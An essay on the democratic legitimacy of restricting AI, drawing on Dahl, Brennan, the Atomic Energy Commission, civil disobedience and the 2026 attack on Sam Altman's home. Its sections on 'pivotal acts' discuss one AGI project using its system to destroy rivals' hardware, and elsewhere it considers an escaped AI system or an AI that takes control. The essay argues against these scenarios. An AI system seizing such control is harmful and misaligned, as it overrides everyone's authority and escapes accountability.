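The idea that the wise should rule goes back at least to Plato's *Republic*. Dahl (1985) takes it seriously in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* and given in Santiago while Chile was under military rule. Many brutal and incompetent governments have claimed to be guardians of the public good, but Dahl does not think this refutes the idea, since democratic ideas would also look poor if we judged them by everyone who has abused them. He chose nuclear weapons because he thought they suited the case for guardianship better than almost any other subject, as few policies are as complex and none could affect so many people.

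Guardians would need moral knowledge of which ends are worth pursuing and what may be sacrificed for them, and technical knowledge of how the world works and what a policy would do. To show how much nuclear strategy depends on moral knowledge, Dahl asks whether a nuclear war can be justified, whether a state may threaten one in order to prevent it, when, if ever, it may use the weapons, which targets it may attack, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. A physicist can calculate how many people a bomb would kill, but is not trained to decide whether to destroy Moscow after Washington has been destroyed. Dahl sees no reason to think that the officials who made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspects that their work may have weakened what ability they had.

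Dahl also thinks that technical experts know less than rulers would need to. Becoming an expert means learning one thing and neglecting others. No single science combines all the fields that government requires, and Dahl would test anyone who claims to have one by asking them to explain their policies in a dozen areas to specialists in each. Many expert judgements also depend on assumptions about how things tend to go, which no science has established. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics relying on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. They were right, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries go back to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply, which would have surprised the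 planners more than it would have surprised people who expect things to go wrong.

These cases show that experts make mistakes, which no sensible defender of guardianship denies. Amateurs might have made more of them. Dahl's argument about risk is more difficult to answer. Suppose one strategy has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but would leave virtually no American alive if it failed. Another is likelier to fail, but would then kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities. If the first strategy fails one time in ten and the second fails four times in ten, the expected toll is the same, a tenth of the population:

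0.1 × 1 = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1

An expert could improve these estimates. Once they are settled, the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose everybody than to lose a quarter of them, and no one is an expert on that. A restriction on AI involves the same kind of choice if it slightly reduces the chance of extinction and almost certainly delays some medical treatments.

Experts do not seem to handle risk more consistently than other people. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to one with a one in three chance of saving all 600. When the question described the same programmes by the number who would die, most preferred the gamble. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

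### Choosing guardians and removing them

Even if some people had all the necessary knowledge, the rest of us would need a way to find them. A panel able to recognise them would apparently need the same knowledge, and then somebody would have to vouch for the panel. This objection is not quite decisive, because patients choose good surgeons without being able to operate. But a surgeon has a record of hundreds of operations that other people can check, whereas nobody has a record of preventing human extinction.

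Guardians must also want to serve the public, which Dahl calls virtue. He distinguishes delegated authority, which people can take back if an official abuses it, from alienated authority, which they give away for good. Guardianship would alienate authority, so the people's only remedy for abuse would be revolution. Dahl adds that rulers whom nobody can challenge tend to get distorted information from their subordinates. In his view, no authoritarian government has found a satisfactory way to identify and train guardians, or to remove those who turn out badly. Schaefer (1986), in *Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, describes citizens under such a government as "political children".

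Dahl concludes that democracy is better than guardianship both at its worst and at its best. A bad authoritarian government is far worse for its people than a bad democracy, and even ideal guardians would deny everyone else the freedom to take part in making the laws. He also argues that a people can learn from its mistakes, but this does not apply to a mistake that leaves nobody to learn. Choosing and removing guardians would still be a problem, and if anything a worse one, because a guardian who was wrong about extinction would be found out too late.

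In *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process*, his 1953 introduction to a collection of essays, Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy and called this a plain fact. *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) quotes the passage at length. Dahl thought secrecy had given a few officials control over the fate of more people than any old-fashioned authoritarian leader had controlled. He believed that even without secrecy, the choices would be too difficult for most people to understand. He allowed that a healthy democracy might just be adjusting to something new, but he feared that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of subjects for which theories of democracy "provide no rational answer". AI seems to belong to that class too. Dahl's later book rejects guardianship without showing that the problem he saw in 1953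 had gone away.

### Brennan's epistocracy

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan proposes epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with more knowledge. It is milder than guardianship because it could keep elections, constitutional rights and the separation of powers. Brennan argues by analogy with juries. If jurors in a murder trial ignore the evidence or decide on a whim, the state has no right to punish the defendant. Voters impose laws on people who did not choose them, and many voters know very little about what those laws do. Brennan concludes that citizens have a claim against an incompetent electorate similar to the defendant's claim against an incompetent jury.

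Brennan discusses several alternatives to democracy. A state could restrict voting to people who pass a test, or give those people extra votes. It could let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws passed by an elected parliament. In another version, everyone votes, takes a short quiz and reports facts such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed, and the estimate decides the election. Brennan claims that a country should prefer whichever system works better, but he does not claim to know that any of these would work better than democracy.

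Brennan's principle can show that a decision lacks authority, but not who has it, so the jury analogy supports less than it seems to. A defendant whose jurors were drunk is entitled to a new trial, but the cleverest person in the courtroom does not gain a right to give the verdict. In the case of AI, the veto is also less cautious than it sounds, because it can stop legislation but not development. If parliament voted for a cap on training runs and the council struck it down, the companies would carry on training.

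Someone must also decide what counts as knowledge. Southern US states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended the tests in 1965, and officials had wide discretion over who passed. Brennan can reply that governments abuse ordinary elections too, and he suggests that the public could decide democratically what competence means. This is a reasonable answer if the test covers basic facts, such as which party controls the Senate. But competence on AI is partly the ability to judge how dangerous the technology is, and a test that assumed an answer either way would exclude many people on one side of the debate over restrictions. For example, a test that treated the danger as established would exclude many people who oppose a restriction.

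Even if the test were fair, richer and better educated people would pass more often, and a test about AI would also favour those who work in the industry. Brennan points out that most people vote for what they take to be the common good, so a privileged electorate would not necessarily vote for its own privileges. But people can sincerely misjudge the common good because they know only their own lives. The statistical version is designed to correct this problem by adjusting for the make-up of the population. Voters would, however, have to accept a result that none of them had voted for and few could check. Christiano's requirement that people be able to see that the law treats them as equals therefore counts strongly against the statistical version.

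### Who the experts on AI are

Christiano worries that experts may be biased, and this problem is hard to avoid with AI because many of the best-informed people work for the companies that a restriction would bind. A government would lose much of the available knowledge by excluding them, but if it put them in charge, it would be asking them to limit their own employers. They may be honest, but if their interests did affect their judgement, the public would have no protection unless it could remove them.

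AI experts also disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest in computer science, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio want superintelligence prohibited for now, while LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at one in ten or higher. Letting experts decide would therefore require a way to choose among them, and whoever made that choice would hold much of the power.

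More research has produced agreement in other fields and might do so for AI. Legislators should take the facts from experts where the experts largely agree, for instance that developers cannot yet reliably explain why a model behaves as it does. They have less reason to rely on experts' forecasts. Dahl cites a review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that expertise was of little benefit in predicting the future across many fields. Dahl also quotes John Kemeny, the mathematician who led the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Kemeny had met distinguished scientists whose beliefs bordered on the religious, and who stated remote possibilities as if they were certain. There are people like this on both sides of the argument about AI.

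### Delegation

Delegation is a middle option between expert rule and a vote on every technical detail: an elected body gives an agency limited authority that it can later revoke. Congress might decide that no company may train a model above some level of danger, and leave an agency to work out which tests measure that danger. Voters and their representatives are supposed to choose the ends and how much risk to accept, while experts choose the means, but the two are hard to separate in practice. When an agency decides how certain a test must be before a model passes, it also decides how much risk the public will bear.

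Delegation can be democratic if it stays responsive to the public and officials remain accountable, as van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, puts it, following the political theorist Leah Downey. Elections alone cannot ensure this, because they are infrequent and cover everything at once. Van Buuren also draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks citizens need ways to contest decisions between elections, such as public inquiries, ombudsmen and tribunals. From this and from Dahl's distinction it is possible to derive five tests of whether an agency restricting AI has delegated authority or has become a guardian:

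- The statute states the agency's purpose narrowly enough for an outsider to tell when the agency has gone beyond it.
- The agency publishes its reasons, including the evidence that a model is or is not dangerous.
- People whom a decision harms can appeal to a court or tribunal that the agency does not control. This should include members of the public who think a model should not have been approved, as well as the developer.
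- Elected authorities can remove the agency's leaders and reverse its policy.
- The agency's powers expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them.

Some of these measures have drawbacks. If a president could dismiss the leaders at will, companies with friends in the White House would get their models approved, so most legislatures would want to require a stated cause. An expiry date forces a review, but it also gives developers a date to wait for, and a divided legislature might let a necessary limit lapse by accident. Publication can reveal how to misuse a model. Van Buuren draws on several theorists to give a useful account of acceptable secrecy, in which officials should say openly what kind of information they withhold and why, the public should be able to argue about that policy, and the information should come out eventually.

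An agency could pass all five tests on paper and still escape control. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes Dahl's worry that most people may not know enough to understand "the terms on which we can safely delegate authority". If so, he writes, we have given up control without noticing, and what looks like democracy is in fact guardianship. Dahl wanted better public information, which would help, but few citizens will read a safety evaluation. Legislators can do more by employing their own experts. Born (2007), in *National Governance of Nuclear Weapons*, notes that the US Congress has research, budget and audit offices that inform it independently of the president. A legislature with similar help on AI would not have to rely on what agencies or companies told it.

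### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States delegated control of atomic energy, and the result shows how delegation can fail without anyone seizing power. After the war, many scientists from the bomb project campaigned against a bill that would have left the armed forces with a large role. Senator Brien McMahon wrote the alternative, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1 August 1946 transferred the field from military to civilian control, as Y-12 National Security Complex's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* recounts. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five civilians whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. At first, civilians did have real control. In the early 1950s, according to Born, the AEC stored nuclear weapons apart from the aircraft that would carry them, and only the president could order their transfer to the military.

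An early dispute supports Dahl's point about moral knowledge. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, partly because they thought it could become a weapon of genocide. Other eminent physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to build it, and President Harry Truman sided with them in January 1950. An elected official was the right person to settle a question that divided the experts for moral as well as technical reasons. But the debate took place almost entirely in secret, so voters had no chance to influence his decision.

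In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. According to the NRC's *History*, the new Act made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging the use of nuclear power and for regulating its safety. The agency tried to protect the public without holding back the industry, but each strict rule made it harder to promote nuclear power. During the 1960s critics complained that its standards for radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. Congress had set up a joint committee to supervise the AEC, but the committee's members shared the agency's bias and became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear power.

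Secrecy made this worse. The 1946 Act restricted information about weapons and fissile material from the moment anyone produced it, and the habit of withholding information spread to matters where the danger was mainly political. In the mid-1960s the AEC commissioned a study of how much harm a large reactor accident could do. The study estimated more harm than a similar one had in 1957, and the AEC did not release the documents until 1973. The documents did not explain how to build a bomb, and they would have helped people who lived near proposed reactors decide whether to object.

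In 1971 a federal appeals court corrected the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from outside, ruling that its procedures for considering environmental damage made "a mockery" of the law that required them. The AEC had already tried to separate regulation from its other work by giving regulation its own director in 1961 and moving the regulators to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1973 the AEC itself asked for a legal separation, and by then supporters of nuclear power wanted one as much as its critics did. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Gerald Ford signed on 11 October 1974, split the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a research and development agency, and both began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

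The AEC failed two of the five tests, those for purpose and published reasons, and for years it did poorly on a third, appeal. It was not a guardian in Dahl's sense, though, because Congress could abolish it and eventually did. That took 28 years, and an expiry date on the agency's powers might have forced the question sooner. Long before then, there were warning signs: the agency counted the industry's growth as its own success, the legislators who supervised it also wanted that growth, and it withheld findings that would have been more embarrassing than dangerous. An AI agency would be prone to the same faults if the law required it both to win a race with China and to keep frontier models safe, and so would the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence. Letting researchers write their own rules, as biologists did at the Asilomar conference of 1975, combines the roles of promoter and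 regulator even more closely.

The failure also harmed the industry. *The demise of nuclear energy*, a study of how the programme lost public support, concludes that the public would not have lost confidence if officials had made different safety decisions early on. This is hard to prove, since the cost of reactors and the accident at Three Mile Island also turned people against nuclear power. But the possibility gives AI companies a selfish reason to want a regulator that is not also their advocate.

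### Weapons beyond democratic control

Splitting the AEC did not give voters more control over nuclear weapons. Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that no reform could do so while the weapons exist. She calls them "out-of-ratio" weapons because a very small number of people can use them to kill a very large number. In her account, the US Constitution restrained war by requiring Congress to declare it and the population to fight it. Soldiers could refuse, and she attributes the Confederacy's defeat in the American Civil War partly to 250,000 desertions. A president can launch missiles without a declaration of war or an army. "We got rid of Congress and the citizens," she says in Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*.

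Scarry also describes how little the public knew. Presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Richard Nixon considered using nuclear weapons several times, and Americans learned of these occasions only decades later, except for the Cuban missile crisis. In a 2004 poll, most Americans guessed that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons, when it had thousands. The poll is evidence that people do not learn about a subject from which their government has excluded them. It supports that conclusion at least as well as the one a supporter of expert rule could draw, that voters are unfit to decide.

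Scarry's claim that the bomb disabled Congress is less convincing. Congress has not formally declared war since the Second World War, but presidents sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to conventional wars in Korea and Vietnam without a declaration, so something other than the speed of missiles must have weakened Congress. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bomb Control* objects that Scarry overlooks a long struggle within the US government and decades of work on arms control. Born points out that Congress refused three years in a row to fund a new ground-penetrating warhead, and that nuclear policy became an issue in the presidential elections of 1960, 1980 and 2000. These examples show that Congress and voters can affect which weapons the country builds, but not that they have any control over whether a president uses them.

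Van Buuren accepts much of Scarry's conclusion but separates the limits on democratic control that the weapons impose from those that governments choose. Leaving the decision to one person makes sense only if a state must be able to retaliate within minutes and with near certainty of success. India plans to retaliate later, which in principle leaves time to consult more people. A first strike is even less urgent. In 1985 the United States estimated it would have two or three days to decide on one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Governments also choose some of the secrecy. US nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to become public, too late to vote against the people responsible. Some secrecy follows from a theory of deterrence under which leaders must appear willing to use the weapons even if they are not. Voters then cannot tell which candidates are bluffing, so they cannot consent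 to what those candidates would do.

Other limits would remain under any strategy. A nuclear war moves too fast for the public to withdraw its support, and it may destroy the courts and parliaments that would hold a leader to account. It also affects people worldwide who have no vote in the countries that have the weapons. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could make their nuclear policies much more democratic. Foreign Policy In Focus goes further and criticises Dahl for asking how society should adjust to the weapons when it ought to eliminate them.

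AI development is, for now, easier to bring under democratic control than a nuclear launch. A frontier training run takes months and a company plans it well in advance, so no single official has to approve it within minutes. An escaped system might require a response within hours, but a legislature can decide beforehand who may order a shutdown, for how long, and who reviews the order. Protecting a model from theft can justify keeping its technical details secret, but it hardly justifies hiding accidents or the results of safety tests. As with nuclear weapons, a mistake with AI may leave no one able to hold officials accountable afterwards. If an agency wrongly approved a system that went on to take control, there might be no court or parliament left to dismiss the agency's leaders, so the agency would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals before the approval took effect.

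## Whether a minority may act without a mandate

An agency with these safeguards can restrict AI only after a legislature has created it, and no legislature has yet limited how capable a model may become. Someone who expects a catastrophe within two or three years may decide not to wait. Whether that is justified depends heavily on the means. A worried minority could sign an open letter or set fire to a house, both without a mandate, but only the letter leaves the decision about AI with the people who already had it.

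Four questions help to separate the cases. The first three are familiar from the ethics of self-defence: whether the act is necessary or something milder would do, whether it is likely to prevent the harm, and whether the damage it does is proportionate to that harm. The fourth is whether other people can hold those who act to account and undo the act if it was a mistake. Self-defence does not usually depend on the fourth question, because someone fighting off an attacker has no time to consult anybody. A plan to stop AI development affects everyone and takes months to prepare, so the people behind it cannot claim they had no time to consult others.

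### Letters, resignations and leaks

Employees of AI companies have more influence than most citizens, because the companies need them. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's software analysed drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse the following year, but other companies took over the work.

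In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on such agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. These efforts gave employees more freedom to speak without limiting which models the companies may train.

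If a few hundred researchers resigned together, they could delay a company's next model, and no voter would have approved the delay. But they would not be ruling anybody, because they would only be withdrawing their own labour and the company could hire others. The stronger objection is the practical one that resigning removes the most cautious people from the company and leaves the decisions to those who stay.

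Whistleblowing is easier to justify as necessary, since outsiders often have no other way to learn that a company has hidden a failed safety test. It can be justified even when it breaks the law. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that successive US governments had misled the public about the Vietnam War. He then gave himself up and stood trial, and the judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct. Ellsberg gave voters information they needed and left the decision about the war to them. It would be quite different for an employee to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) to prove that the model was dangerous, because nobody could recall the copies.

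### Civil disobedience

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. By acting openly and accepting the legal penalty, protesters show that they respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified in a nearly just society when an injustice was serious and clear and ordinary appeals had failed. In his account, protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice and leave the decision to the majority.

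In 2025 police in San Francisco arrested members of the group Stop AI who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The protesters did little damage, and the company could end the disruption by calling the police, so this kind of protest does well on the tests of proportion and answerability. It less clearly passes the test of necessity, because opponents of AI can vote, sue and campaign, whereas many of the Black Americans who marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 could not vote. The protesters can reply that ordinary appeals have achieved little, since most Americans tell pollsters they want limits and Congress has imposed none.

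Rawls's requirement that the injustice be clear is harder for the protesters to meet. Anyone could see that a lunch counter refused to serve Black customers, but informed people dispute the forecasts used to judge whether a training run endangers everyone. The protesters could instead describe the injustice as a few companies exposing the public to a risk without asking. They can show this without settling how large the risk is, and a court or legislature could remedy it.

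Secret sabotage is not civil disobedience in Rawls's sense, even if nobody is hurt. Someone who secretly disables a data centre is trying to make the majority's opinion irrelevant and hopes to avoid the penalty.

### The argument for a pivotal act

In its disputed version, a pivotal act is one AI project's use of its own system to stop all the others. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for one, and that at least a dozen of them meant it seriously. He sets out their argument in three steps, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities:

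1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. So the first group should use its AGI to destroy the hardware of the other projects.

Critch accepts the first two steps, though in the second he would say that the world, rather than the group, allows the other projects to continue. He argues that the third step does not follow, because the group need not do the job itself. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising systems, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

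Critch also thinks the intention does harm long before anyone could carry it out. A company planning to attack its rivals must hire people willing to do so, and other institutions will not trust it. Its staff will start to suspect colleagues who have doubts. If rivals learn of the plan, perhaps from employees who leave, they have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and to build AGI first. If the company does build AGI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody can stop them. All of this makes a careless mistake more likely. Critch wants humanity to have some means of shutting down hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to plan or control it.

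In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch distinguishes an outcome from the single act that might bring it about. His example is a network of devices that would shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. One company could impose the network on the world, or several states and companies could each build and install part of it under their own authority. He admits that the second way needs much more coordination, but thinks it is safer because the world would change gradually and no one would have reason to fear a sudden seizure of control.

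The people he criticised had several answers. One commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* wrote that supporters of a pivotal act had considered outside help but did not expect to get it. The commenter argued that there is no use saying the job belongs to the United Nations if nobody can persuade it to care. Another suspected that most supporters would give a pivotal act a low chance of success, and regulation a lower one. On this view, the dispute is mainly an empirical one about how easily governments can be persuaded.

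Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer was more hostile. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Critch quotes, had argued that no AI is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to stop every other project. His example of an act that would stop them was burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. Critch was not sure whether Yudkowsky was recommending this. Replying to the follow-up, Yudkowsky asked who would run the shutdown network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a frightening example on purpose, and that Critch's alternative sounded gentler only because it was vague.

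Yudkowsky is right that the network would need an alarming amount of power, but this does not show that a company may take that power for itself. Citizens can contest a monitoring scheme that their governments agreed on and can vote out the ministers responsible, whereas a company that had disabled everyone else's hardware would answer to nobody. The pivotal act also requires an AI that reliably does what its builders intend. If the builders are wrong about that, the AI could destroy the world, and only people eager to use it would have checked it first.

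Events since 2022 partly support both sides. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that found unknown security flaws in decades-old software. According to reports collected in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, senior US officials questioned AI executives about the security of their models, and others urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos. Critch expected roughly this reaction from outsiders. The pessimists can point out that by the end of September the reaction had led to an accord that no court can enforce.

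### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every AI project has good intentions, allowing each to act on its own judgement makes mistakes more likely. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider cases in which any one of several groups can do something that affects them all. Each group estimates, with some error, whether the act would be good. The act happens if even one group thinks it is good, so the most optimistic group decides for everybody.

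Suppose that a drastic act would in fact be harmful, and that 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it good. The probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

The harmful act is more likely than not to happen, even though each group is right 95 per cent of the time. With 5 groups the probability would be about 23 per cent, and with 100 it would be over 99 per cent. With 20 groups, it would fall to 5 per cent only if each group erred about once in 400 cases.

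The group that acts is also likely to be badly mistaken. If the estimates follow a normal distribution around the truth, a 5 per cent chance of error means that the act's true value is about 1.64 standard deviations below zero. The highest of 20 estimates is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the truth, which puts it slightly above zero even though the act is harmful. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, since the winner is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. A group that is alone in wanting to act should therefore doubt its estimate, however carefully it made it.

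Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that a minority considering whether to act alone should be less willing to do so than its own estimate of the action's value suggests. It could discuss the evidence with others in a position to act, follow the typical judgement among them, or leave the decision to an institution that represents everyone.

The 64 per cent figure holds only if the groups' errors are independent, but AI researchers read the same papers and often know one another. If all 20 groups always made the same judgement, the probability that at least one acts would be only 5 per cent. In a case between these extremes, the shared evidence could be sound nine times in ten, when each group has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the act, and misleading one time in ten, when each has a 41 per cent chance. Each group would still err 5 per cent of the time on average, but the probability that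 at least one acts would be about 26 per cent.

Asking the other groups is also less useful when errors are shared. If errors are independent and a group may act only when at least 11 of the 20 agree, the groups will wrongly approve the harmful act about once in two billion cases. In the example of shared evidence, they will approve it about once in 70, because whatever misled the first group probably misled the others too. To catch such errors, a group has to consult people who do not share its sources or its social circle, and a legislature with public hearings is one way to reach them.

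The calculation so far assumes that the act is harmful. People who fear extinction will object that doing nothing may be the greater danger. Suppose instead that the act is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each group independently recognises a good act 60 per cent of the time. A good act is then practically certain to happen if any group may act alone, and about 76 per cent likely if 11 must agree. Letting groups act alone therefore raises the chance that a good act happens by 24 percentage points, and the chance that a bad one happens by 64. This is worthwhile only if a good act would do more than about 2.6 times as much good as a bad one would do harm.

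Someone who expects inaction to end in extinction may think the ratio is far higher than that. But a pivotal act that went wrong could also cause extinction, in which case the gain and the loss are about equal. A better objection to the majority rule is that groups may be too timid. If each recognises a good act only a quarter of the time, at least 11 of the 20 will agree to it in fewer than one in 200 cases, and the majority rule does worse than letting any group act alone.

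An intermediate rule would require any 3 of the 20 groups to agree before acting. Even with groups this timid, a good act would still happen about 91 per cent of the time, and a bad act only about 8 per cent of the time. The danger of inaction is therefore a reason to reduce how many must agree well before it is a reason to let one group act alone. Agreement among three companies makes an error less likely, but it does not give them authority over everybody else.

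The same reasoning applies to building superintelligence. If 20 companies could each build it, and each had a small chance of wrongly judging its system safe, one of them would probably go ahead. An AI company that invokes the unilateralist's curse against saboteurs should accept that it is also an argument against the company's own freedom to build. Requiring unanimity, on the other hand, makes good restrictions too easy to block. If 20 governments each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good restriction, at least one would block it 64 per cent of the time.

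### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill the head of an AI company. A few days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

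In May the accused man pleaded not guilty in a California court to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI and was going through a mental health crisis. At a July hearing she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If she is right, the case is little evidence of what arguments about extinction lead mentally well people to do.

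Campaigners against AI, including the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, condemned the attack at once. The accused had been active on PauseAI's public Discord forum two years earlier, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. Some critics thought the condemnations were not enough. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an opinion piece hostile to the campaigners, argues that people who expect extinction and judge acts by their consequences have no principled reason to stop at petitions. It challenges them to say what they would do if democracy proves too slow. The piece also treats gunfire near Altman's home two days later as a second attack on him, although OpenAI said it was unrelated.

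Altman responded in a blog post. He called fear of AI "justified", asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" and said that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Platformer, which condemned the violence as wrong and useless, agreed with him about democracy but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor then vetoed. OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union to weaken the AI Act and backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms. As Platformer notes, people who believe that they can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. This does not excuse an attack, but it gives the companies their own reason to want legislatures that can restrict them.

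### Yudkowsky's argument for lawful force

Yudkowsky answered the challenge to the campaigners in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He accepts that a ban on superintelligence would rest on force, since every law does. But a state that works well uses force in ways people can foresee and avoid. Someone who knows the tax office may punish them for not paying can pay the tax. The sources of lawful force are few, and people can learn their rules, whereas nobody can learn the rules of every stranger who might attack them. "Let it be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided," he writes. An unjust law may still do great harm, but people who can avoid its penalties by obeying are better off than people who can be attacked at any moment.

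His second argument is that unlawful force would not work:

1. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban has to be effective in every country.
2. No executive, researcher, company or data centre is indispensable. If one disappears, others buy the chips and continue the research.
3. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity. Everyone would still die, slightly later.
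4. Only states acting together can apply force reliably everywhere, which is why he wants a treaty to put AI chips under international supervision.
5. Violence by individuals would therefore not prevent extinction, and it would turn the public and politicians against the people trying to obtain a treaty.

Yudkowsky compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. However desperate the parent is, the child will not recover. One commenter objected that an attacker would not see himself this way, because he sees an AI executive as one of the causes of the disease. The objection is fair, but it weakens the comparison more than the argument, which depends on step 2, that someone else would take over the executive's role. The history of Project Maven suggests that this happens easily.

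Step 3 is less secure. Another commenter pointed out that if Google's AI laboratory closed, the world might gain months to pass laws or make the technology safer. Yudkowsky concedes "slightly more time". If time is valuable, an act that gains some is of some use, unlike killing puppies, so he needs step 5 to show that the political damage would outweigh the delay. As partial evidence, he notes that some people who want faster AI development have taunted its opponents for not being violent, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought violence would work. But people who think the danger is imaginary might taunt those opponents without considering whether violence would work.

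### The record of violent and nonviolent campaigns

Yudkowsky also says that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often, but he gives no figures. The best-known ones come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute much of the difference to participation, because many more people will join a march or a strike than an armed group, and soldiers are less willing to fire on protesters.

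These figures are only loosely relevant to AI. The campaigns tried to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or win independence, and none of them had to stop an activity in every country. They were also mass movements, so they are weak evidence of what one attacker can achieve. Groups may choose violence where peaceful protest is already hopeless, which would lower the success rate of violent campaigns even if violence made no difference to the outcome. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded only 53 per cent of the time on average, and Chenoweth later found that since 2010 their success rate had fallen to about a third, and that of violent campaigns to under a tenth.

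Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) deals with a closer case, a minority seeking new laws in a democracy. Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. White voters near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic, and those near violent ones less likely. He estimates that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, which was probably enough to elect Richard Nixon, who had promised to restore law and order.

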